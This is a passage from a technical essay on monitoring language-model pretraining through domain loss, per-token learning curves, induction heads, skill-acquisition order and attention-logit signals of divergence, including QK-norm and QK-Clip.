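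A more serious problem with comparing stages, which Shravan acknowledges, is that the evaluation sets changed, so some domain losses are not comparable. It relies on code, STEM and individual Indian scripts because their test sets supposedly became harder, not just different. If that is right, the table underestimates the improvements. Scoring the 2B checkpoint on the 9B stage's test set would directly check whether the test sets became harder.

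Hindi and the Devanagari script had the highest losses among the Indian scripts at 9B, despite having the most data. This is probably because their test sets were larger and more varied, which may have made them harder.

Even with reliable domain losses, a change in mixture can make the average misleading. Suppose each domain keeps its 2B loss, with web text counted as exactly 4.1, and only the planned shares change to those of the 9B stage. Leaving out the reserved data, the average falls from 3.68 to 2.76, although the network has learned nothing. Using the 9B losses for code and STEM lowers it further, to 2.34. About two thirds of the total fall comes from the mixture. A team can avoid this problem by logging a second average whose domain weights never change:

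$$\text{loss}_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_i w_i \,\text{loss}_i$$

A change in mixture can also push the average up. Shravan's training loss climbed whenever harder text entered the mixture, then came down as the model adapted. The held-out loss kept trending down, so the team knew the harder data was not doing damage. A jump caused by a new mixture should coincide with the switch. Scoring the last checkpoint before the switch on both mixtures shows how much of the jump comes from the change in text rather than from training on it.

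The model's headline losses combine several of these distortions. Shravan presents the average training losses at the end of the four stages, 3.29, 2.24, 2.05 and 1.78, as one continuous descent. But the last figure, for the 120B model, comes from training on questions and answers, with only the answer tokens counted. At the end of its ordinary pretraining, that model had a loss of about 2.40, higher than the 9B model's 2.05. Because the data mixtures and the tokens counted differed, these losses don't show whether the larger model was better or worse.

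The actual mixture may also differ from the planned one, which is another reason to log token counts for each domain. During the 9B stage, a loader fault caused roughly 10 billion of 17.5 billion tokens to come from the reserved data, which should have supplied 8%. Poor shuffling can cause similar trouble, as it did in Marin's later 32-billion-parameter run.

### Using domain loss to choose the data

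Some teams use domain losses during training to decide how much of each source to include. Raw loss is a poor guide because weighting by it favours the text that is hardest to predict, including text that is mostly noise. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) uses excess loss instead. It trains a small reference model, then a second small model, and gives more weight to domains where the second model's loss is furthest above the reference model's. A large model then trains on the resulting mixture.

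In the DoReMi experiments, the large model's held-out loss improved on every domain, including those that DoReMi downweighted. Much of what a model needs to learn is evidently common to several domains, so code loss may fall for reasons other than the code in the mixture.

Sheared LLaMA, also from 2023, used domain loss to guide the retraining of a language model that had been made smaller by pruning. The losses showed that the pruned model had kept more of its ability on code from GitHub than on web text from C4, so the domains recovered at different rates when it was retrained on the original mixture. The team set a target loss for each domain and shifted data towards the domains furthest from their targets. Domain loss detected a real difference inside the network here, and the researchers knew the cause because they had done the pruning themselves.

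More recent methods, such as that of Li and colleagues, adjust each domain's weight at every step. This makes the average training loss harder to interpret, because the loss and the weights affect each other. Measuring loss on a fixed held-out set that isn't used to adjust the weights avoids this problem.

Automatic selection can also neglect whole domains. At the 5B stage, Shravan used a selector that favoured text whose weight updates resembled those from a set of benchmark examples. These examples were mostly in English, so the selector alone would have given the model very little Indian-language text, and Shravan therefore reserved part of every batch. The average loss over the selected data would not have shown the problem, because that data would have included hardly any of the neglected text.

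### One domain across many models

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of loss on its own code that compares finished base models rather than tracking loss within a single run. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models have gone below 0.8. Pachocki proposes loss as a metric that developers could share when setting safety standards.

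Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The early decline was uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being nearly three years apart. Much of the early decline therefore came in one step, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

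OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, which may have distorted the losses in that early period. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published losses may not correct for this change. If the new tokenizer cut the code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that compressed the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference equals about two years of progress at the early rate. An uncorrected change could therefore hide gains before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with what followed. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Publishing the same record in bits per byte would show whether the tokenizer change distorted the losses.

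The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the result. Scoring all the models on the same text removes some of the sampling error. However, a small sample of one company's code may not represent code in general, let alone other text.

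The acceleration could also be real but temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together in a model from about March 2026. If so, the network's predictions did improve sharply, but the new slope includes a period of catching up and may not last. The dates fit this explanation, but they would also fit a lasting acceleration. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of time, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

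Loss on a fixed text also does not reflect what happens after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a combined index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35–75%). The estimate changed little whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data. The choice of domain may therefore matter less for broad comparisons across models than it did within the Marin run, where a trailing space reversed the direction of a curve.

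## Can a finer breakdown of the loss show when a skill is learned?

Domain loss is an average over every token in a source, so, like the overall loss, it can barely change when the model learns a new skill. If a skill cuts the loss by 2 nats on the 0.1% of tokens that need it, the average falls by only 0.002 nats. In a slice of the text where 5% of the tokens need the skill, the average falls by 0.1 nats.

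A slice holds fewer tokens, so its loss is also noisier. If a slice contains a fraction $f$ of all tokens, and the relevant tokens are $e$ times as common there as in the whole text, the fall in loss grows by a factor of $e$ and the sampling error by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{f}$. The ratio of the fall to the sampling error therefore grows by a factor of $e\sqrt{f}$. In this example $e$ is 50. A slice that contained every relevant token would hold 2% of the text, and the ratio would grow by a factor of about 7. If the slice contained only a tenth of the relevant tokens, that factor would drop to about 2.

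The same arithmetic explains how sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a toy model that learns separate skills one at a time. Its loss after $s$ steps is roughly the combined frequency $p_i$ of the skills it still lacks:

$$\text{loss}(s) \approx \sum_{i \text{ not yet learned}} p_i$$

If a few skills are common and many are rare, and the model learns the common ones first, each new skill lowers the loss by less than the one before. The total loss then falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill abruptly.

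### Learning curves for single tokens

Real training looks at least partly like this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and followed the loss of individual tokens in a fixed validation set. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each one:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\bigl[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\bigr]$$

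Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. The loss on token $i$ falls by $\Delta_i$ to a final level $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The fall is centred on step $\tau_i$, and $\lambda_i$ sets how abrupt it is. For most tokens, the loss stayed level, fell over a short period and then levelled off again. The falls had similar shapes once the curves were lined up by $\tau_i$. Many falls came early in training, and progressively fewer came later. That distribution of times, combined with one average shape, was enough to reproduce the slope of the overall loss curve.

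A good fit doesn't prove that learning was sudden, because a small $\lambda_i$ describes a slow decline equally well. An intervention gives better evidence that learning times are meaningful. Wang's team selected texts with many tokens that a small model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Training on more of these texts from step 2,000 onwards made validation loss fall 11% faster. Learning times evidently help predict which texts are useful at which stage of training, but a fall in loss on one token doesn't necessarily correspond to a separate mechanism.

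Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) checked whether such falls repeat in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained five models with 124 million weights, each with a different random seed and data order, and measured the loss on a million tokens of unseen text at 222 checkpoints per run. The average loss fell smoothly, but individual tokens suddenly became easier or harder to predict. For example, 269 tokens ended with a very low loss despite large rises during training, and 92% of these had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits that later reversed.

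A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. An unlucky batch can't explain this, because the runs used the data in different orders. Something in the networks changed in a similar way each time, although the loss alone doesn't show what.

Token frequency accounted for 76% of the variation in when the models learned each token. The models' predictions most resembled plain token frequencies at around step 1,000, and later resembled the statistics of two-token sequences, then three, four and five. The loss on a slice of chemical terms might therefore fall later than the loss on a slice of cooking terms only because the chemical terms are rarer. Comparing slices within the same band of token frequency removes most of this effect.

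An early fall in a token's loss can also be misleading. Chang and colleagues date a token's acquisition to the point where its loss has fallen halfway from chance to its own minimum, so a tiny early improvement counts if nothing better follows. They looked at 122 tokens that seemed to be among the earliest learned, although the preceding words made them very unlikely. For 96% of these tokens, the models' predictions were never more than 5% better than chance.

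### Repetition, position and induction heads

Two other breakdowns concern how a network uses the text it has already read. Tokens late in a document are easier to predict than early ones because more context is available. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into an in-context learning score:

$$\text{score} = \text{loss at token 500} - \text{loss at token 50}$$

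If the losses at the two positions are 2.6 and 3.0, the score is 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4. Improvements that lower both losses equally, such as better estimates of word frequency, don't change the score.

In models with more than one layer, the loss gap between the two positions grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. The ordinary training curve had a small bump in the same window, the only place where it stopped flattening and improvement visibly sped up. The change therefore affected enough tokens to show in the average loss.

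During the same window, the models formed induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the model's predicted probability that the same token comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the one after it. Olsson's team identified induction heads by running the models on repeated sequences of random tokens and measuring how much each head attended to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

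Splitting the loss by repetition connects the heads to the score. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying would lower the loss on repeated continuations and raise it on changed ones, whereas a general improvement would lower both. The two changes together are therefore much more specific evidence of copying than a fall alone.

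Olsson's team also intervened by modifying the attention keys so that each could include information from the previous token, which allows even a single layer to form induction heads. One-layer models, which normally never go through the transition, now did so, and two-layer models went through it earlier. The unmodified models had the same training schedule, which is an important control because the learning-rate warmup in the small models overlapped with the start of their transition. In a separate test, the team switched off attention heads in trained models and found that almost all in-context learning in small models without feed-forward blocks depended on induction heads.

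The evidence weakens as the models grow, as Olsson and colleagues set out themselves:

| Models | Checkpoints per run | Induction heads contribute | Induction heads account for most in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 1–6 layers | 200 | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| With feed-forward blocks, 1–6 layers | 200 | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Full-scale, 13 million to 13 billion weights | 14–15 | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

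The team did not switch off attention heads in the full-scale models, and it saved those models' checkpoints at doubling intervals. The four smaller full-scale models have only one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at about 4.3 billion, so two changes that seem to coincide could have happened well apart in training.

The score is also a poor guide to later progress. It settled near the same value in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion weights, although the larger model predicted every position better. Larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before either position the score compares.

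*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a causal test on Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, using ten random seeds for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Imposing the attention patterns of 16 selected heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the earlier model mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

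The jump came at very different steps for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. This is compatible with the similar curves that Chang and colleagues found across runs, because their comparison only requires a token's curves to resemble each other more than they resemble other tokens' curves. The timing can still differ widely between runs, so a team monitoring one can't conclude that a skill is overdue just because another seed learned it earlier.

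### Several skills behind one token

Even a single token's loss can mix skills. In 348 + 275, predicting the tens digit requires adding 4 and 7 and also carrying 1 from the units. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate such contributions by splitting each change in loss according to the direction in which the weights moved. For a direction $b$, a token loss $\ell$ and a weight change $\Delta\theta$, the contribution is approximately

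$$(b \cdot \nabla \ell)\,(b \cdot \Delta\theta)$$

plus a correction for curvature. If movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.3 and movement in another raises it by 0.3, the ordinary loss shows nothing, but the decomposition shows both. The method, called POLCA, uses directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply at successive checkpoints.

One test of POLCA used a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. The highest share of tokens involving a carry in any of those groups was 51%, compared with 97% for POLCA. About 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss had flattened, while none of the groups from ordinary loss curves did.

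The comparison probably favors POLCA somewhat. POLCA groups the tokens separately for each direction, which gives it more chances to produce one nearly pure group. It also drops the tokens whose loss rises along a direction, which removed 47% of tokens on average. Still, the researchers knew in advance which sums had carries, so the match is hard to dismiss.

A second experiment, with a model of 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, is less conclusive. POLCA found groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, but Kangaslahti and colleagues named these groups after inspecting them. The method also needs frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment) and compute-intensive curvature calculations, so it is practical for research but not for large-scale pretraining.

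### Why the average slows down

Opposing changes also affect the overall curve. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found that loss improves quickly at first and then slows abruptly, at around steps 3,700 to 6,000 in their models and in two from the OLMo family. They call this loss deceleration. Either the losses on individual tokens had begun to change less, or their changes had begun to cancel out. To separate the two, they measure cancellation as

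$$D = 1 - \frac{\bigl|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\bigr|}{\sum_i |\Delta \ell_i|}$$

where $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in loss on token $i$. If one token improves by 0.6 and another gets worse by 0.5, the average improves by only 0.05 and $D$ is 0.91.

During the slowdown, the average size of the changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which on its own would slow progress by a factor of 1.5. Meanwhile, $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so the share of change left after cancellation fell from 50% to 5%, a factor of ten. Cancellation therefore explains most of the slowdown. A flattening average doesn't mean that the network has stopped changing.

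Mircea and colleagues trace the cancellation to gradients that pull in opposite directions for different tokens. The copying that helped with "Dursleys" and hurt "Mrs Potter" could produce such gradients. But random fluctuation of the weights also lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others. The team reduced the influence of this fluctuation by comparing each checkpoint with one at twice as many steps, and $D$ was lower over longer intervals. Anyone logging $D$ should therefore keep the interval fixed and not treat a rise as a sign of any particular skill.

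### The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis

A team can also define the skills first and test each checkpoint for them. These tests can show differences between models that the average loss doesn't. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compared models trained briefly on symbolic data before ordinary text with a model that skipped the symbolic data. Their final perplexities ranged from 11.07 to 11.18, a difference of about 0.01 in loss, but the models still differed on simple tasks. Their scores on these tasks kept improving throughout the run of about 100 billion tokens.

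Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, propose the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which says that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that depend on them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or translating a word. They also wrote 38 composite tasks that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", so the prerequisites of each composite task are known from how it was built.

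The tested models came from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. Their checkpoints came from the first trillion tokens of training, or fewer for models with shorter runs. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. Models learned copying and simple pronoun resolution first, then changing case, word forms and translation, in that order. Harder reasoning and most composite tasks came later. The rank correlation between two models' orders (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The orders were similar even across families trained on different data.

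The order depended heavily on the definition of "learned". When Liu's team instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They reasonably argue that a weak model can reach half of a poor final score early without being able to do the task. But the fixed threshold may also inflate agreement. Tasks that a model never learns tie for last place in its order, so the orders of two models that fail the same hard tasks will correlate partly because of those ties.

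Small tests add noise to the order. Some of the logic tasks have only 12 questions, which gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points near the 80% threshold. A model could cross that threshold a checkpoint early or late by chance.

The evidence on prerequisites is more mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite skill emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved finding a first letter, where a model may be able to use a shortcut. The prompt format might also make the simple task harder than it looks.

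Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the accuracy curve of a composite task without testing intermediate checkpoints on it. For each task they averaged the network's internal activations at the point where it begins a correct answer. This gives a vector that represents the task. They predicted the held-out task's accuracy at step $t$ from the accuracies $a_j(t)$ of the other tasks:

$$\hat a(t) = \sum_j w_j\, a_j(t)$$

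The weights $w_j$ depend on how similar the task vectors are, and don't change over training. Across nine models and 26 held-out composites, each model's mean R-squared was between 0.68 and 0.84. Individual results varied a lot. For one model, R-squared was 0.99 for translating French into capitalized English but 0.51 in the other direction.

These figures make the predictions look more accurate than they are. R-squared here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it ignores errors in level and scale. A predicted curve that rises from 10% to 30% would score perfectly if the actual curve rose in proportion from 20% to 80%. For the largest model, using only simple tasks as the basis raised R-squared from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error in predicted accuracy grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. Most of the curves also rise during training, so they correlate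 anyway.

The method does not forecast new skills either, because it builds a task's vector only from prompts that the model answers correctly, so the model must already be able to do some of the task. The result does support the idea that tasks with similar internal representations tend to have similar training histories. The order in which skills appear is more useful for monitoring. If a model could translate words but still failed at copying, something would probably be wrong with the data, the test or the model.

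### From a falling slice to a new skill

In a small enough problem, a drop in one slice of the loss can identify exactly which skill was learned. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to predict 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The average loss fell in jumps, and splitting it by output position showed that each jump came from the network learning the rule for one bit. When they added the correct attention pattern by hand, the network learned almost immediately, which confirmed that it had been missing this pattern.

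Ordinary text has no such answer key, so a drop in loss on one slice needs a control. If a 0.1 drop on repeated surnames reflects a new skill, loss on equally rare surnames that appear for the first time should stay roughly level. If both fall, the network may just be getting better at names, or the learning rate may have dropped. Formatting can also change the loss on a slice, as trailing spaces did in the Marin run.

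Some skills develop gradually, so an alarm triggered only by sudden drops in loss would miss them. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports that models learning abstract algebra from examples had a sharp drop in loss when they learned to copy facts from the prompt. Later mechanisms, such as recognizing the identity element, developed gradually and together.

A threshold in the metric can make gradual progress look sudden. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an influential argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that many abilities no longer seem to appear suddenly when researchers replace all-or-nothing scores with smooth measures such as loss. Suppose all ten tokens of an answer must be right and errors are independent. As accuracy on each token rises steadily from 80% to 95%, the share of perfect answers climbs from 11% to 60%.

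Baherwani and colleagues respond that their jumps appear in the probability of the correct token, which is continuous. This only partly answers the objection, because probability is $e^{-\text{loss}}$ and can jump even when the loss falls steadily. For example, if the loss falls by 1 nat per checkpoint from 7 to 0, 63% of the rise in probability comes in the last interval. Their experiment with transplanted attention patterns is much stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the shape of any curve.

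Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report an early transition in a model with 3.6 million weights that writes one character at a time. The transition didn't show in the loss, but it did in measures such as the number of correct words. This result has a similar difficulty, because a word counts as correct only when every character is right, so steady progress on characters could produce much of the apparent transition.

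Searching for slices after seeing their losses creates false discoveries. Paloma has 546 domains, so comparing each one across 100 pairs of checkpoints gives 54,600 chances to find a fall in loss. Sampling noise alone would produce a fall of more than three standard errors in about 74 of these comparisons. One simple safeguard is to choose the slice using half of the held-out text and measure its loss on the other half. If a second run is available, a real fall should also appear there, though perhaps at a different step.

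The checkpoint interval also limits how precisely a change can be dated. The Pythia models have checkpoints 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a change that took 900 steps could look instantaneous. Liu and colleagues report checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart, though 20 checkpoints spread over a full trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart. The whole transition that Olsson and colleagues describe took about 2.5 billion tokens, so it could fit between two of these checkpoints. Logging loss by position and by repetition during the run avoids this problem and takes little extra computation, because the program already computes the loss on every token.

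## Do attention logits and attention entropy warn of trouble?

As an induction head forms, it learns to put most of its attention on one useful token. A failing head can look much the same in the logs, except that one token gets nearly all the weight regardless of the text. Researchers have tried both attention logits and attention entropy as warnings of divergence, but most of the evidence concerns the logits.

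### From logits to entropy

For one query with logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ over $N$ tokens, the softmax gives token $j$ the weight

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Dividing one weight by another cancels the sum, so $\ln(a_i/a_j) = z_i - z_j$. Suppose a head puts probability $1-\varepsilon$ on one token. The other $N-1$ tokens share $\varepsilon$, so at least one of them gets no more than $\varepsilon/(N-1)$. The logits of those two tokens must therefore differ by at least

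$$\ln\frac{(N-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

Attention can be very sharp without logits in the thousands. Putting 99% of the weight on one of 8,192 tokens requires a gap of at least 13.6 between the largest and smallest logits. If the other tokens share the remaining 1% equally, the entropy is 0.15 nats, compared with 9.01 when all tokens have equal weight.

Large logits don't guarantee low entropy either. If every logit is 4,000, the weights are equal and the entropy is at its maximum. If two tokens tie at 4,000 and the rest are at zero, the entropy is 0.69 nats. Once a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the entropy is practically zero whether that token's logit exceeds the others by 30 or 3,000, so only the logits show whether the gap is still growing.

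Attention logits can grow quickly because they scale with the lengths of both the query and the key, so doubling both lengths quadruples the logit. If a head attends to two tokens whose logits differ by 2, the token with the higher logit gets a weight $a$ of 0.88. Doubling the lengths widens the gap to 8 and raises the weight to 0.9997, and doubling them again widens the gap to 32. The gradient that could correct the weights is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which falls from 0.1 to 0.0003 and then to about $10^{-14}$. By then the softmax has saturated, and a head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token gets almost no correction.

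When two large attention logits are nearly tied, a small update can make the head switch abruptly from one token to another. For example, if both logits are 4,000, a 0.1% change in one key moves its logit by 4, which shifts the weights from 50–50 to 98–2.

### Logit thresholds for divergence

Two papers from 2023 established both signals as warnings of unstable training. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai et al.) connected very low attention entropy to instability and proposed limiting each weight matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. *Small-Scale Proxies for Large-Scale Transformer Training Instabilities* (Wortsman et al.) showed that high learning rates make attention logits grow until the loss diverges, even in small models. A largest logit above about 10,000 at step 2,000 predicted divergence.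 This threshold was the same across model sizes, so a team could look for trouble in small runs.

*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* tested whether bad data produces the same warning. The researchers mixed random tokens into clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, using 20 random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged with the same training settings. Noise made from only five different tokens did the most damage, and deeper models were much more fragile. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights diverged in three of 20 runs with 5% noise.

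To compare divergence caused by noisy data with divergence caused by high learning rates, the researchers chose noise levels and learning rates that made a model with 540 million weights diverge about equally often. They then measured the largest attention logit at step 1,000. With clean data and high learning rates, divergence occurred in settings where this logit exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data, the threshold was about 1,800, and the logit never exceeded 4,000, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs diverged. Both thresholds held in two larger models and in a mixture-of-experts model.

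The study suggests using the thresholds to diagnose why a run diverged. If its logit was between 1,800 and 4,000, the data is the more likely cause. The weights were also smaller in the noisy runs than in the high-learning-rate runs, which supports the distinction. However, the noisy runs all used a lower learning rate, which tends to keep both logits and weights smaller. Runs with noisy data and a high learning rate would show how much of the difference comes from the data.

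A setting that crosses the threshold is risky, but a particular run in it may still succeed. In settings above the threshold, at least one of the 20 seeds diverged. Every diverging run exceeded the threshold, but so did some stable ones. Suppose that 5 of 20 runs diverge, and that all 5 cross the threshold along with 10 stable runs. An alarm at the threshold would go off for every failure, but two thirds of the alarms would be false. Crossing the threshold is therefore a good reason to reconsider the learning rate or the data before starting an expensive run, but not to abandon one that is going well.

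It is also uncertain how far ahead the reading can warn of divergence. The researchers chose step 1,000 because the earliest divergence happened then, so the reading gave no warning for that run. They attribute the difference between their threshold of 4,000 and Wortsman's 10,000 to measuring earlier, with a shorter warmup and fewer training steps. A team with a different schedule would need to find its own threshold.

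*Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) reports two variants of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that stayed stable with every random seed despite large attention logits. It concludes that stability depends on how sharply the logits respond to changes in the residual stream, and that their size alone doesn't determine it. In a version of GPT-2 without layer normalization (which rescales the vectors entering each block), the largest logit rose from 40,000 to 6.2 billion in about 30 steps before the run failed. Logging every 100 steps, the default in AMD's guide, could have missed the entire rise.

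### Sharp attention without divergence

Attention can also become too sharp without causing a visible failure. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 270 million weights whose upper layers developed low-entropy attention very early, while the lower layers were still learning the features those heads attended to. By 3% of training, disabling the queries and keys in the upper half of the network raised perplexity by 82, so the model already depended heavily on them.

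The researchers then cut the learning rate to a quarter of its normal value for only those queries and keys early in training. Entropy in the upper layers stayed high for longer, and final perplexity, averaged over three seeds, improved from 26.80 to 26.30. The model also reached the original final loss with 13% fewer tokens. Halving the learning rate for the whole network raised perplexity to 31.42, so slower training in general doesn't explain the improvement.

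Early low entropy was a sign of a real but modest problem here, and no run diverged. The upper-layer logits averaged only about 1.3 in magnitude, so an alarm set for logits in the thousands would never have gone off. Entropy was more useful for detecting the problem than for fixing it. When Zhu and colleagues directly kept it from falling too low, perplexity improved only slightly. Changing the type of feed-forward block helped more, because it reduced the unstable input that drove the logits up.

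### QK-norm and QK-Clip

Teams can limit attention logits in two main ways. QK-norm rescales every query and key before the head compares them. For a query $q$ with $d$ entries, the usual form is

$$\hat q = \frac{q}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j q_j^2}} \odot \gamma_q$$

where $\gamma_q$ is a vector of learned gains that multiplies the result entry by entry. Keys get the same treatment with their own gains. If all the gains are 1, every query and key has length $\sqrt d$, so no logit can exceed $d/\sqrt d = \sqrt d$. For heads with 128 dimensions, this limit is 11.3. Logits can then range from −11.3 to 11.3, which is wide enough for the gap of 13.6 in the earlier example. The head can still focus almost entirely on one token, but longer queries and keys no longer sharpen its attention.

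In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, QK-norm prevented every divergence, including at the noise level where all 20 runs had failed without it. Clean data still gave the lowest loss, so QK-norm didn't undo the damage from the noise. Marin also switched to QK-norm during its 32-billion-parameter run.

QK-Clip instead acts only after the logits grow too large. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used it to train Kimi K2 in 2025 (the model is unrelated to K2-Horizon). *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how QK-Clip measures the largest logit in each head and, if it exceeds a threshold (100 for Kimi K2), shrinks that head's query and key weights. If the largest logit is 400, for example, halving both sets of weights reduces it to 100. Moonshot reported no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens, but a single run can't show how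 many spikes the clipping prevented.

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, compared QK-norm with QK-Clip in models with 400 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. QK-norm gave a lower training loss throughout and a higher average benchmark score (46.3 against 44.8). When the learning rate was deliberately set too high, the model with QK-Clip diverged at step 884, after its largest logit had grown rapidly, while the model with QK-norm kept learning. Han and colleagues caution that results from such small models don't establish what happens at the largest scales.

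QK-Clip can also affect training that isn't diverging. Das, Verma and Mishra (*Muon-RT*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, to use software tools. They used Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of each update across its directions. QK-Clip raised accuracy from 69.1% to 73.2% with a version of Muon that lacked momentum (a running average of past gradients), but lowered it from 74.2% to 66.0% with their own variant of Muon. Fine-tuning differs from pretraining, but the result is a reason for teams to test QK-Clip with the optimizer they plan to use.

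QK-Clip keeps pushing the logged logit back towards the threshold, so the number of times it clips becomes a more useful signal than the logit itself. With QK-norm, the logit no longer shows whether the original queries and keys are growing, so a team would have to log their lengths separately. QK-norm's learned gains are also worth logging, because they can still raise the limit on the logits.

### Faults in low-precision attention

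Huang and colleagues look for faults in the weight updates instead of measuring logits. They were concerned with rounding errors in FlashAttention, since training often uses 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Random rounding errors largely cancel out, but errors that keep pushing the weights in the same direction build up. Over $n$ samples, the consistent part grows in proportion to $n$ and the random part only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. If each sample adds a consistent error of 0.01 and a random error of typical size 1, the consistent part reaches 10,000 after a million samples, while the random part is only about 1,000.

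Huang's team therefore expected a fault to concentrate the updates in a few directions. They tested this on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion weights, of which each token uses 1 billion. They created a fault by removing binary digits from the attention outputs and gradients that FlashAttention uses to compute its updates. The harshest setting kept only the leading digit, so 1.9 became 1 and 3.9 became 2. Two milder settings kept one or two more digits.

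To measure concentration, they took the change in the attention weights over 500 steps and computed its singular values $\sigma_i$, which give the size of the change in each independent direction. They used the effective rank and a simpler measure, the stable rank:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4, while values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.33.

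By step 15,000 of the harshest run, the stable rank of the updates was 51% of its value in a healthy run, and their effective rank was 87%. The loss and gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on a benchmark was still improving. The loss didn't start rising until about step 19,000, roughly 4,000 steps after this warning. The size of the updates would have given little warning, since it was 104% of the healthy value. Both ranks of the weights were also close to their healthy values, at 96–97%, because the weights still contained everything from initialization and earlier training.

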